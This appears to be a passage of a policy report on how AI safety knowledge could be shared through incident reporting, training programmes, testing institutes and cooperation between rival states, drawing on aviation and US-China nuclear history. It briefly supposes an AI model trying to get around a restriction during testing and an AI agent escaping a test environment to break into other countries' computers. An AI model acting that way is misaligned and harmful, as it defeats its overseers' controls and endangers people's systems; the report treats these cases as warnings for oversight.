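AI also involves far more organisations than aviation. In 2018, 46 airlines contributed to the FAA's shared data. A general-purpose AI model may have millions of users in hospitals, schools, banks and homes, and no single organisation sees all the ways it fails. Wei and Heim think pesticides are a closer comparison, because farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies each see part of the harm and pass on what they know.

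Such a network can work if somebody combines the reports. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim describe how the FAA tracks collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute, and together they cover an estimated 91% of collisions. Cybersecurity lacks this coordination. In the US, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, so it is difficult to combine the information.

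Visits between companies, as in the nuclear industry, could suit the few frontier developers. They would need some changes, because these companies compete directly and a visiting engineer could learn a rival's commercial secrets. Each team could consist mostly of independent evaluators and engineers who no longer work for a competitor. The regulator would be harder to reproduce. A nuclear operator that ignores INPO risks losing its licence to run a plant, but there is no legal penalty for ignoring the White House commitment of September 2026.

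AI staff also have less protection than pilots, and their own safety is less at risk. A pilot who keeps quiet about a hazard may die in the next crash, but a flawed model will probably not harm the engineer who failed to report it. Labour unions help run one of the FAA's voluntary reporting programmes, and Wei and Heim say that AI companies have almost no unions. A confidential reporting system would therefore have to earn the trust of individual engineers, who may worry about their jobs or visas.

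The lesson that applies best to AI is that sharing information needs the support of an organisation that can get others to act on it. Nuclear operators, railways and airlines seem to have learned more when a regulator or independent investigator followed up. The chemical programme had the least power to make companies act, and its results are the most disputed. For AI, an investigator could study a serious incident, publish recommendations and later check which developers had followed them. Confidential reports of lesser problems could go to a separate body with no power to punish, as they do in aviation.

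Companies should not decide alone which near misses deserve attention, since airlines and NASA both overlooked warnings that seemed harmless. If an AI model tries and fails to get around a restriction during a test, its developer may treat the attempt as a curiosity, but an analyst who sees similar reports from five developers has much better reason to worry.

Aviation's 83% improvement is a poor guide to how much AI companies could achieve. Airlines had standard equipment, their accidents were obvious, and a regulator could ground them. Even in aviation, nobody knows how much of the improvement was due to sharing.

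## What do governments and international bodies propose?

Governments and international bodies have proposed many ways to spread knowledge about AI safety, but few of their proposals are legally binding. The main exception is an EU law that requires companies to train their staff, and the EU weakened it in July 2026. Most of the others are declarations, voluntary codes and training projects. These would teach practitioners, help governments and companies exchange expertise, or help countries that have little AI expertise.

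### Teaching students about misuse

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have made the most direct attempt to teach people who build AI. Since 2023 they have developed material for science and engineering degrees and run workshops for students. They worry that civilian research can help armies, criminals and terrorists without the researcher intending it. For example, if a student publishes an algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones, an armed group can download it.

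The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) set aside about €1.78 million for the project over three years. The Council asked UNODA and SIPRI to get civilian researchers more involved in preventing "diversion and misuse" of their work. It also specified that the project was not meant to create new standards or regulation, so the organisers could only persuade people.

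The student workshops lasted two days each. UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) records 24 participants from 17 countries in Malmö in November 2023, 18 from 13 countries in Tallinn in February 2024, and 18 from 11 countries in Lisbon in June 2024. A fourth workshop followed in Brussels, and in May 2025 students joined researchers and lecturers for a fifth in New York. For the Brussels workshop, the organisers looked for motivated master's and doctoral students from a mix of countries and disciplines, and paid their travel costs. Applicants needed no knowledge of ethics or international security.

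Participants carried out their own risk assessments and took part in red-team and blue-team exercises, in which one side looks for ways to abuse a technology and the other looks for ways to prevent that abuse. Those who completed the Brussels workshop were to receive a certificate from the UN.

Only 60 students attended the first three workshops, so the project depends on lecturers using the material in their own courses. If 100 lecturers each taught it to 50 students a year, it would reach 5,000 students annually. The organisers held four roundtables with teaching staff. FARI's *Responsible Innovation and the education of future AI practitioners* describes one of them, a two-hour session in Brussels.

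#### What the handbook teaches

In July 2025 UNODA published the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer, 2025) for lecturers and individual readers. The handbook explains how decisions about what to develop and release affect the risk of misuse, and how practitioners can assess and reduce that risk during research. It includes classroom activities in which students discuss how somebody could misuse their research and what technical measures they could take against it.

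The handbook describes responsible AI as safe, secure, legal, ethical, trustworthy, and socially desirable and sustainable. Safety here means that the system performs as intended and that its designers have reduced the chance of failure and the damage a failure would cause. Security means that it resists attacks and misuse.

The same three researchers give more specific advice in a report on the whole project, *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025). They argue that researchers have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The student with the drone algorithm could consult the university's ethics board, ask peer reviewers about possible harm, leave some details out of the paper or release a less capable version. The student should also check whether research partners can be trusted with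 anything left unpublished.

This is useful advice about misuse, but it would do less to prevent accidents. Learning to ask how a stranger might abuse a skin cancer app does not teach a student to check whether the app works on dark skin. The habit of thinking about consequences may carry over from one problem to the other, but the project did not test this.

#### Did it work?

UNODA's accounts of the workshops list attendance, nationalities and activities, but include no measure of what students learned or how they later worked. The Council planned to base its evaluation on quarterly reports written by UNODA and SIPRI themselves. The organisers also chose the students from applicants, partly for their motivation, so even good test results would be weak evidence of how an ordinary class would respond.

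The project, whose organisers consulted more than 200 experts over three years, provided some evidence about why training is scarce. Boulanin and colleagues report that science and engineering degrees generally leave out responsible innovation, with a few exceptions such as New York University and Delft University of Technology. Some governments fix the curriculum, and many courses have no room for more material. Universities also promote researchers for publishing, so delaying a paper to assess its risks may hurt a young academic's chances of promotion. Large universities often have a review board that could help, but junior researchers reportedly often don't consult it, even when they should.

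These obstacles resemble the ones practitioners describe in industry. A handbook can help lecturers who want to teach the subject but have no material, but it cannot make room in the timetable or change how universities promote staff. Boulanin and colleagues therefore also want governments to give universities incentives to teach responsible innovation, and want academic leaders to count this teaching towards promotion.

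The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended the EU-funded project to 31 March 2026, without adding money, because participants from lower-income countries were finding it harder to get visas. UNODA planned to use the extra time to hold an event in one of their regions. The handbook remains available after the project ends, but readers cannot gain tacit knowledge from it.

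### UNESCO's ethics curricula

In the 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, agreed that countries should develop "AI ethics curricula for all levels" and teach the ethical and social aspects of AI alongside technical skills. They also agreed to work towards AI literacy for the general public.

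UNESCO's recommendation is not binding and provides no dedicated budget for teaching. UNESCO asks states to report on their actions and helps them assess how ready they are for AI. These assessments can show that a country has no ethics courses for engineers, but not whether existing courses prevent harm.

Boulanin and colleagues class the recommendation as aspirational, unlike later texts that set practical requirements. Ministries can still cite it when they want universities to teach ethics. A school lesson on AI and a course for people who build hospital software would both count towards its goals, though they would have very different effects on accidents.

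### Europe's duty to train staff

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people operating and using those systems for them. Companies had to take account of what those people already knew and where they would use the system. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks.

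The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace companies' duty on staff AI literacy with a task for governments, which would only have encouraged companies to train people. The final amendment kept the duty on companies but made it easier to meet. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados.

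The original wording already said "to their best extent", so the change is smaller than it first appears. It may mainly affect evaluation. A company that had to aim for a sufficient level had a reason to test its staff, but now it can more easily point to the course it offered, whether or not staff learned from it.

Article 4 also does more for users than for developers. A hospital with a sepsis model could comply by teaching nurses what an alert means and how often it is wrong. That might prevent some harm, since people who know a tool's weaknesses rely on it less. But the article does not specify what developers should know about hazard analysis, or about leakage and other known failures. A software company could give its engineers a general introduction to chatbots and reasonably say that it had supported their AI literacy.

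Smaller companies may need more practical help. At a roundtable with UNODA and SIPRI, they asked for short risk-management frameworks tailored to them, with checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers. As with any checklist, companies could fill these in without properly considering the risks.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments began to discuss the most capable models at a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

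At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed that their public institutes should cooperate on safety science, including by sharing information about models' limitations and risks. Separately, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and "to work toward information sharing". These were political promises with no penalty for breaking them.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had adopted a more detailed text in October 2023, an eleven-point voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The fourth point asks developers to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with other companies, governments, universities and campaigners. None of the eleven headings mentions training the people who build the systems.

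Boulanin and colleagues praise the code for covering the whole life of a system, but find it too general to tell a developer which risks to test first, how to test for them or what expertise is needed. A company that already has experts can work this out, but others will know what the code aims for without knowing how to achieve it.

The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Its seven themes included safe and trusted AI, skills, science and access to computing. Its voluntary declaration took note of a proposed "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice.

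### The network of institutes

Government institutes that test AI have turned some of these promises into regular work. Their network, founded in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is closer than the declarations are to the testing and international work that Arnold and Toner suggested in 2021.

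The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). Its members still test for dangerous behaviour.

Governments have learned partly by running the same tests together. After a first exercise in November 2024, they examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages in a second exercise, described in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. Its subjects included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's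 *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

Joint tests are useful because small differences in method can produce very different results. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of attempts. An institute that tries each task once will report a failure rate of about 10%. One that tries each task ten times and counts it as failed if any attempt fails will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but a minister comparing them could conclude that one country had received a much more dangerous model.

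In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance on such problems, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is written for outside evaluators as well as the institutes. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test for a given purpose, make results comparable, keep records and find errors in the test itself. It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, since a badly written prompt can make a capable model look harmless.

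Advice published by individual members reflects more of their own judgement. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole product and not just the model inside it. France's advises evaluators with little money to decide first which results would change someone's decision, then start with quick tests. Canada's advises evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but to withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks.

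People without access to a frontier laboratory can use this expertise. Evaluators mostly learn from it how to find faults, but it gives them no power to make a developer fix them. In late 2025, Boulanin and colleagues also found that many of the institutes were still working out what their job was.

The members do not always want the same things. The US institute hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, but it is not among the participants named for the second and third joint tests. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the institute, said the institute would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

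Companies seem more comfortable with these institutes than with the public or the UN. In private discussions with UNODA and SIPRI, representatives of several large developers said they preferred sharing details of their tests with other companies and government agencies, because publication could help people get around safeguards. They thought the institutes could become centres of expertise and receive formal reports. The largest companies also favoured light national regulation and doubted that a UN agency could react quickly enough. Academics and campaigners suspected that the companies also wanted to avoid expensive international rules.

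### Helping countries with little capacity

Most countries have no institute that can test a frontier model. The UN has therefore concentrated on what it calls capacity-building, which includes training, access to computers and data, and help with writing rules. A 2024 General Assembly resolution, proposed by China, called for more international cooperation on capacity-building.

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. Recurring themes included narrowing the gap between countries, building capacity and infrastructure, and protecting human rights and children. Smaller countries can use the dialogue to describe what they need, but it cannot require anyone to provide it.

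The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global fund for AI capacity with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing. Contributions would be voluntary.

In the UN, too, no single body handles the whole subject. UNESCO works on ethics and education, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) on standards, and UNODA on disarmament. Boulanin and colleagues propose that the ITU help countries pool their experts and testing equipment. A country that cannot afford its own institute might then borrow a team to examine a model before its hospitals adopt it.

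#### China's plan and the new organisation in Shanghai

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published its own *Global AI Governance Action Plan* and proposed a new world organisation, according to Fudan University. Under the plan, which is not binding, countries would share information about AI's safety risks and threats, and leading countries would help developing ones through training, joint laboratories and platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments.

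A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

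SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries soon joined WAICO, but that it was still settling its leadership and governance in August. WAICO operates outside the UN system, though Guterres attended the signing. Caixin Global (2026) sees the organisation as a sign of China's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure.

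The most concrete offer at the 2026 conference was 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries, which CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) mentions alongside WAICO. That is a large number compared with the UNODA workshops. How much the courses improve safety depends on the syllabus, since a course can teach people to build an AI product without teaching them to look for its faults.

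### What scientists have asked for

Some of the most ambitious proposals come from scientists, who have no power to carry them out. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading researchers from China, North America and Europe, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

In their first statement, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and asked governments to fund independent safety research in at least the same proportion. This goes further than a call for training because the money would pay for the time that practitioners often lack.

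The scientists' 2024 statement from Venice treats safety as a global public good, meaning every country benefits from safety work wherever it is done. It proposes that national safety authorities cooperate through an international body, and that governments, companies and donors fund independent research into safety and into ways of checking that others keep their promises. Participants at a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai also asked governments to require safety assurances from frontier developers.

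These statements are not binding, and they cover research more than the teaching of ordinary practitioners. Their main value may be to show politicians that experts from rival countries can agree on a technical agenda. Turning that agenda into shared work is much harder when governments fear giving each other a military advantage.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who teaches or shares with whom | What | Binding? | Evaluated? |
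|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNODA–SIPRI project | UN staff and researchers teach students and lecturers | Preventing misuse of civilian AI | No | Attendance reported, but not learning |
| UNESCO Recommendation | States teach students and the public | AI ethics and literacy | No | States report on policies |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Companies teach their staff | AI literacy | Yes, but no guaranteed level of skill | No required measure of learning |
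| G7 code | Developers share with companies, governments and others | Risks and incidents | No | Some companies report on themselves |
| Bletchley and Seoul texts | Governments, institutes and companies share with each other | Safety research and information about models | No | No agreed measure of results |
| New Delhi declaration | Countries and organisations share with each other | Tools, tests and good practice | No | No agreed measure of results |
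| Network of institutes | Institutes share with each other and with outside evaluators | How to test models and agents | No | It tests models, not its effect on practice |
| UN Global Dialogue | Countries and organisations share with each other | Needs, policies and ways to build capacity | No | Attendance reported |
| China's plan and WAICO | Countries with more AI expertise train and work with others | AI skills, infrastructure and safety | The plan is not; the founding agreement is a treaty | Training places counted, but not results |
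| Scientists' dialogues | Researchers advise governments and developers | Safety research, funding and limits | No | No measure of influence |

Most organisers report attendance and training places because these are easy to count. None of the proposals requires a trial that could show whether trained practitioners find more faults. UNODA and SIPRI could have included a small trial cheaply by asking students to assess a risky project before the workshop and a similar one six months later.

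### AI skills or AI safety?

Critics can reasonably object that most of this training teaches people to use AI and treats safety as a minor topic. UNESCO's literacy goals cover the whole public, Article 4 mainly concerns people who operate AI systems, and capacity-building often means providing computers and technical skills. Training in general skills may even lead to more accidents if it helps organisations adopt AI faster than they learn to test it.

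Lower-income countries have a strong case that they need both general AI skills and safety training. Their hospitals, banks and ministries will use models built elsewhere whether or not anyone local understands them. A health ministry cannot check a diagnostic app without people who can handle data and run a model, so general skills have to come before safety training or alongside it. At the Geneva dialogue, the demand for capacity came with demands to protect human rights and children. In UNODA and SIPRI's discussions, practitioners from countries that build little AI were also more supportive of international regulation, partly because they expected their countries to suffer more from AI's wider effects on society.

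This answers the claim that general skills are a distraction, but it doesn't show that they are enough. Epic's developers had plenty of technical skill, and their sepsis model still performed poorly at Michigan. A course for beginners needs some time for studying known failures and practising how to find them.

Safety training would not need to take up much of an existing course. If each of the 5,000 training places offered in Shanghai came with a 40-hour course, and a tenth of that time went on testing systems for faults, this would provide 20,000 hours of safety training. The first three UNODA workshops provided about 840 hours, based on 60 students attending for two seven-hour days. Adding four hours to an existing course should also cost far less than flying people to a new one, because the existing course already has teachers and students.

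Local teachers could make those hours more useful by choosing local examples. The institutes' test of safety rules in different languages depends on people who speak each language well enough to recognise a harmful answer. A developer in California may have nobody who can do this for Amharic or Lao. An engineer in Ethiopia or Laos who is trained to test models could find faults the developer missed, but the developer would need a way to receive the report and somebody whose job is to act on it.

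## Can rival states share safety expertise without arming each other?

Sharing a safety lesson may help a competitor's product or, between rival states, the other side's armed forces. Governments have already faced this military risk with nuclear weapons, and US officials have cited one nuclear episode as a precedent for AI.

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These coded locks stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. As Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), both countries clearly stood to gain from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

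### Why simple methods travel more easily

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases in which the United States could have shared methods for keeping nuclear weapons safe. It shared basic methods with the Soviet Union, withheld complex ones from China and Pakistan, and shared complex ones with Russia after the Cold War. Fear of accidents alone cannot explain this pattern, because an accident with a Chinese or Pakistani weapon would also have been a disaster.

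Ding's explanation starts with the technology. An early PAL was essentially a combination lock on a weapon. Once engineers know that such a lock works and is worth having, they can design their own. They don't have to visit the other country's laboratories or see its warheads, so one country can explain the idea to the other in conversation.

More complex safety methods are often part of the weapon's design. For example, a warhead is one-point safe if an accidental detonation at any single point in its conventional explosive cannot cause a significant nuclear blast. An engineer can hardly explain how to achieve this without discussing how the warhead works. Much of the expertise is also tacit, so engineers from both countries have to work together to share it. Each side may then learn things the other wants to keep secret. Governments allow this only if they trust the people involved, and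 that trust comes from regular contact between engineers. A government may want to help a rival but be unable to because its engineers barely know their counterparts.

Four cases are not many, and they differ in other ways. Russia was in turmoil in the 1990s, which gave Washington an urgent reason to help protect Russian weapons. Helping a near-equal with safety also gives away fewer new ideas about weapons, and Russian engineers had less to learn from Americans than Chinese engineers did. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had carried out about 45.

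The law may also have mattered. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that Chinese scientists had already asked for help with PALs in the early 1980s, when Harold Agnew, a former director of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited their test site. Agnew took the request to Washington, where officials refused because they said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted. The treaty's ban on assistance mainly concerns states without nuclear weapons, and China already had them, so the objection was weaker for China than for Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state.

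### Building contact, then losing it

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried to build the kind of contact that Ding considers necessary. When he visited China's weapons laboratories in 1994, his model was the work that American and Russian weapons scientists had been doing directly together since 1992 to keep Russia's nuclear materials safe after the Soviet Union collapsed.

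Hecker and his colleagues had reason to worry about China's weapons too, because they concluded that China relied on strict handling procedures for safety and had apparently not made its warheads one-point safe. Hecker recommended starting with basic scientific research, which he considered the best way to build trust, along with work on controlling nuclear materials and on weapons safety.

The US government approved a much narrower programme, limiting the first joint work to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies oversaw the contacts. Many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Los Alamos scientists lost the close ties they had begun to form with Chinese weapons designers. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent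 a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear materials.

The exchange between the weapons laboratories ended in 1999. A committee of the US House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, concluded that China had stolen design information about the most advanced American warheads. Scholars at Stanford University found that some of the committee's facts were wrong and some of its conclusions unwarranted. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons development. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and advised against abandoning scientific contacts. Hecker says the government ignored this advice. China then cut off contact with the US laboratories for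 several years.

Attempts to restart the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a senior US official to state that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree on "legal", but officials who believed the accusations made by Cox's committee would not accept "beneficial". Hecker learned that the accusations had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, because even their relatives and friends had come to believe the scientists' achievements were stolen.

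This history supports Ding's view that complex help depends on regular contact, but it also shows that contact depends heavily on politics. The engineers were willing to meet, but their governments first restricted the meetings and then stopped them. Hecker ran the American side of the early exchange, so he naturally has a favourable view of it.

### The training centre near Beijing

Cooperation on civilian nuclear sites recovered in the 2000s. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped China better protect large amounts of radioactive material held at 11 facilities near the venues. In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, which opened in March 2016 in Fangshan, on the outskirts of Beijing. It trains people from China and the surrounding region to protect and account for nuclear materials. Hecker considers it one of the most modern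 centres of its kind.

The centre falls between Ding's simple and complex cases. Guarding a storeroom properly takes practice, so a leaflet would not have been enough, but trainees can learn it without seeing a warhead. Hecker believes the security methods also reached China's weapons sites through a civilian institute. He admits the Americans aren't sure how much those sites adopted, because they had lost direct contact with the sites.

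Stanford University ran a parallel exchange with Chinese nuclear experts, including people from the weapons laboratories. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes six workshops held in Beijing between 2014 and 2019. The participants discussed which threats mattered and what a defence would have to achieve. The organisers largely avoided the design of security equipment, because some of it was sensitive and they thought China could already build whatever it needed.

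In one workshop, young professionals from both countries imagined how terrorists might obtain radioactive material and spread it in a fictional city. In the next, they compared arrangements of radiation detectors that might stop the attack. The fictional city let them practise together without discussing the weaknesses of a real one. The method also involved building a shared model of a problem, even when the two sides disagreed about the numbers to put into it, which let them discuss the disagreement.

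By 2026 little direct contact between weapons scientists remained. Hecker wrote in July that cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories had not recovered from the events of 1999, and the pandemic had interrupted Stanford's workshops in early 2020. The most durable results are the training centre and what Chinese staff have already learned. Brandt and Hecker also see the professional relationships formed at the workshops as a starting point for future work, although these fade if people stop meeting.

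### Four risks of sharing AI safety research

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research rivals could do together. They consider four risks:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways, because some safety methods also improve performance.
- It could help a rival catch up, either through its results or through the knowledge and equipment that the partners share.
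- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do to a power grid may need to know where the grid is weak.
- It could give a partner an opening to cause harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both countries will use.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train the system. Protocols are agreed procedures and good practice. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of models.

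| Area | Dangerous capabilities everywhere | Helping a rival catch up | Exposing secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

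Protocols are the most suitable expertise for rival states to share because they mostly record what all the parties already know. For example, two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident without giving each other access to their laboratories. A shared definition also cannot contain a back door, though a country can still shape an international standard to favour its own companies.

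Verification suits cooperation between rivals because the partners can decide in advance what to check. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew what the others would see. For AI, an inspector might confirm how much computing power a company had used without learning how it designed the model. Developing verification tools jointly also helps, because each country is more likely to trust a tool that its own engineers helped to build.

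Verification has risks. An inspector in a data centre may notice how the building is protected, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification tool so that it can cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. The risk of sharing evaluations depends on what they test. Testing whether a model invents facts reveals little of military value, but testing whether it can help with a cyberattack may require expert knowledge of attacks.

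These ratings are Bucknall and colleagues' judgements, not measurements. They cover the risks of each kind of cooperation but not how much safety it would bring. Protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little that is new to either side. But the most valuable method is not always the most complex, as the early PALs show.

### Three things a country might share

One way to combine the two studies is to ask what a rival would have to learn to use the help, and what else it would learn in the process.

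#### A course syllabus

A syllabus is the closest of the three to an early PAL. Suppose a US university gives a Chinese one its full course on known failures, including the leakage that misled users of Epic's sepsis model. Lecturers can use it without visiting an American laboratory, and most of the material will already be public. Its risks are similar to those of a protocol, and Bucknall and colleagues rate a protocol's risks as minimal in all four categories.

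The university should still check for harmful exercises, such as one that has students coax instructions for a weapon out of a model. An exercise that teaches them to recognise a misleading test result is harmless. A syllabus also conveys little tacit knowledge, but the lecturers could share some in a joint online seminar on an old, fully documented accident.

#### A test for biological risk

A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is much harder to share because it combines several kinds of knowledge. States can share the general idea as easily as the idea of a coded lock. The procedure is also fairly safe to describe, such as how to compare people who have the model's help with people who don't, and how many of each to recruit.

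The questions and model answers, however, may explain which steps in making a weapon are difficult and how to get past them. The test may also come with elicitation methods. Bucknall and colleagues point out that one such method, telling a model to "think step by step", made models much better at many tasks. A government that wanted a model to be good at designing weapons could also use the test score to measure its progress.

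The test is also complex in Ding's sense, because somebody has to judge whether an answer would help an attacker or only sounds expert, and a written marking guide cannot fully replace an experienced biologist.

It makes sense for rival states to share their testing procedure but keep their questions private. Each country could write its own questions, test its own models, and report the results in a common format. Without a way to verify those results, each would have to trust the other's report. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure computing environments that allow testing while keeping the test data private. If those work well enough, one country could eventually test the other's model without revealing its questions. Both would first have to trust the environment, which is a good reason to work on verification before sensitive evaluations.

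#### Engineers on secondment

Lending engineers to a rival state's developers passes on the most expertise and carries the most risk. An American safety engineer who spent six months at a Chinese developer could teach colleagues there which test results to distrust and how to investigate a strange answer. The engineer would also learn how the company works, and its staff would learn how American developers organise research.

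Hecker's account suggests that this last kind of knowledge may matter most. In his view, Chinese weapons scientists were less interested in specific American secrets than in how American laboratories did science, because a way of working can stay useful after the secrets are out of date. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines. A visiting AI engineer could help the hosts run better experiments of every kind, including ones that make models more powerful, without revealing any code.

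A secondment between frontier developers in rival countries is therefore a poor first step. A safer version would bring engineers from both countries to a university in a third country, where they would develop an open-source verification tool. They could also use Stanford's method and work through a fictional accident, such as an AI agent from one country spreading through the other's hospital networks. They would learn how their counterparts think about an emergency without showing each other a real model. If these meetings went well for several years, their governments would have more reason to allow closer work.

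Sharing safety expertise between rival states is easier for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect, because many of the AI researchers already know each other. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. But most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author, and co-writing a paper reveals less than working inside a company.

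### The case against sharing

Critics can point out that a rival may describe military work as safety work. In October 1994, Chinese weapons scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They carried out a test that week without telling their visitors. According to a history by Hui Zhang that Hecker cites, the test was meant to demonstrate principles for more advanced warheads, which later enabled China to put several on one missile. But the safety claim had some basis. China said its last test, in July 1996, used a conventional explosive that is much less likely to go off by accident.

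AI has the same ambiguity. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents but also makes the model more useful to an army.

Making AI weapons safer may also lead states to use them more. A government that worries about losing control of an AI weapon may not deploy it, but it may deploy the weapon widely if a rival's engineers show it how to make the weapon more reliable. If the shared method prevents half of the accidents per system, the total number of accidents falls only if the government less than doubles the number of systems it uses. If the method prevents 80% of them, the total falls as long as the government uses fewer than five times as many systems. Even if accidents become rarer, the country that shared the method may now face a stronger army.

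This objection is serious for methods that a military system needs before anyone would dare to use it, but much weaker against a course on data leakage in hospitals. It also applies to a country's own safety research, yet most people do not see it as a reason to leave systems unsafe.

Cooperation also gives spies an opportunity, and both sides have used it. Of the five Americans who visited Chinese weapons sites in 1990, only two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three were knowledgeable about nuclear weapons but were associated with intelligence analysis. Any exchange on AI would probably attract similar visitors, so organisers should assume that whatever they show a guest will reach the guest's government.

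### The case for sharing

The main reason to help a rival is that its accidents can harm other countries. An AI agent that escapes from a Chinese test environment could break into American computers, and the reverse is equally possible. The victim might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate. That would be less likely if both countries understood how such accidents happen.

Exchanges also let a government learn about its rival. Hecker says that the visits of the 1990s gave Americans an unprecedented view of China's weapons laboratories, and that the United States lost one of its few sources of information about them when the exchange ended. Former US officials similarly argued in 2026 that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

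Refusing to cooperate may also fail to isolate a rival. After the exchange with the Americans ended, China continued to work with Russia's weapons institutes. Hecker's review of Russian sources found many mentions of joint work on weapons science but few of nuclear security and safety, the subjects that had interested the Americans most. The sources are incomplete, since neither country publishes much about this work. Still, the American withdrawal did not isolate China's weapons scientists, and it may have left them without the partner that cared most about safety.

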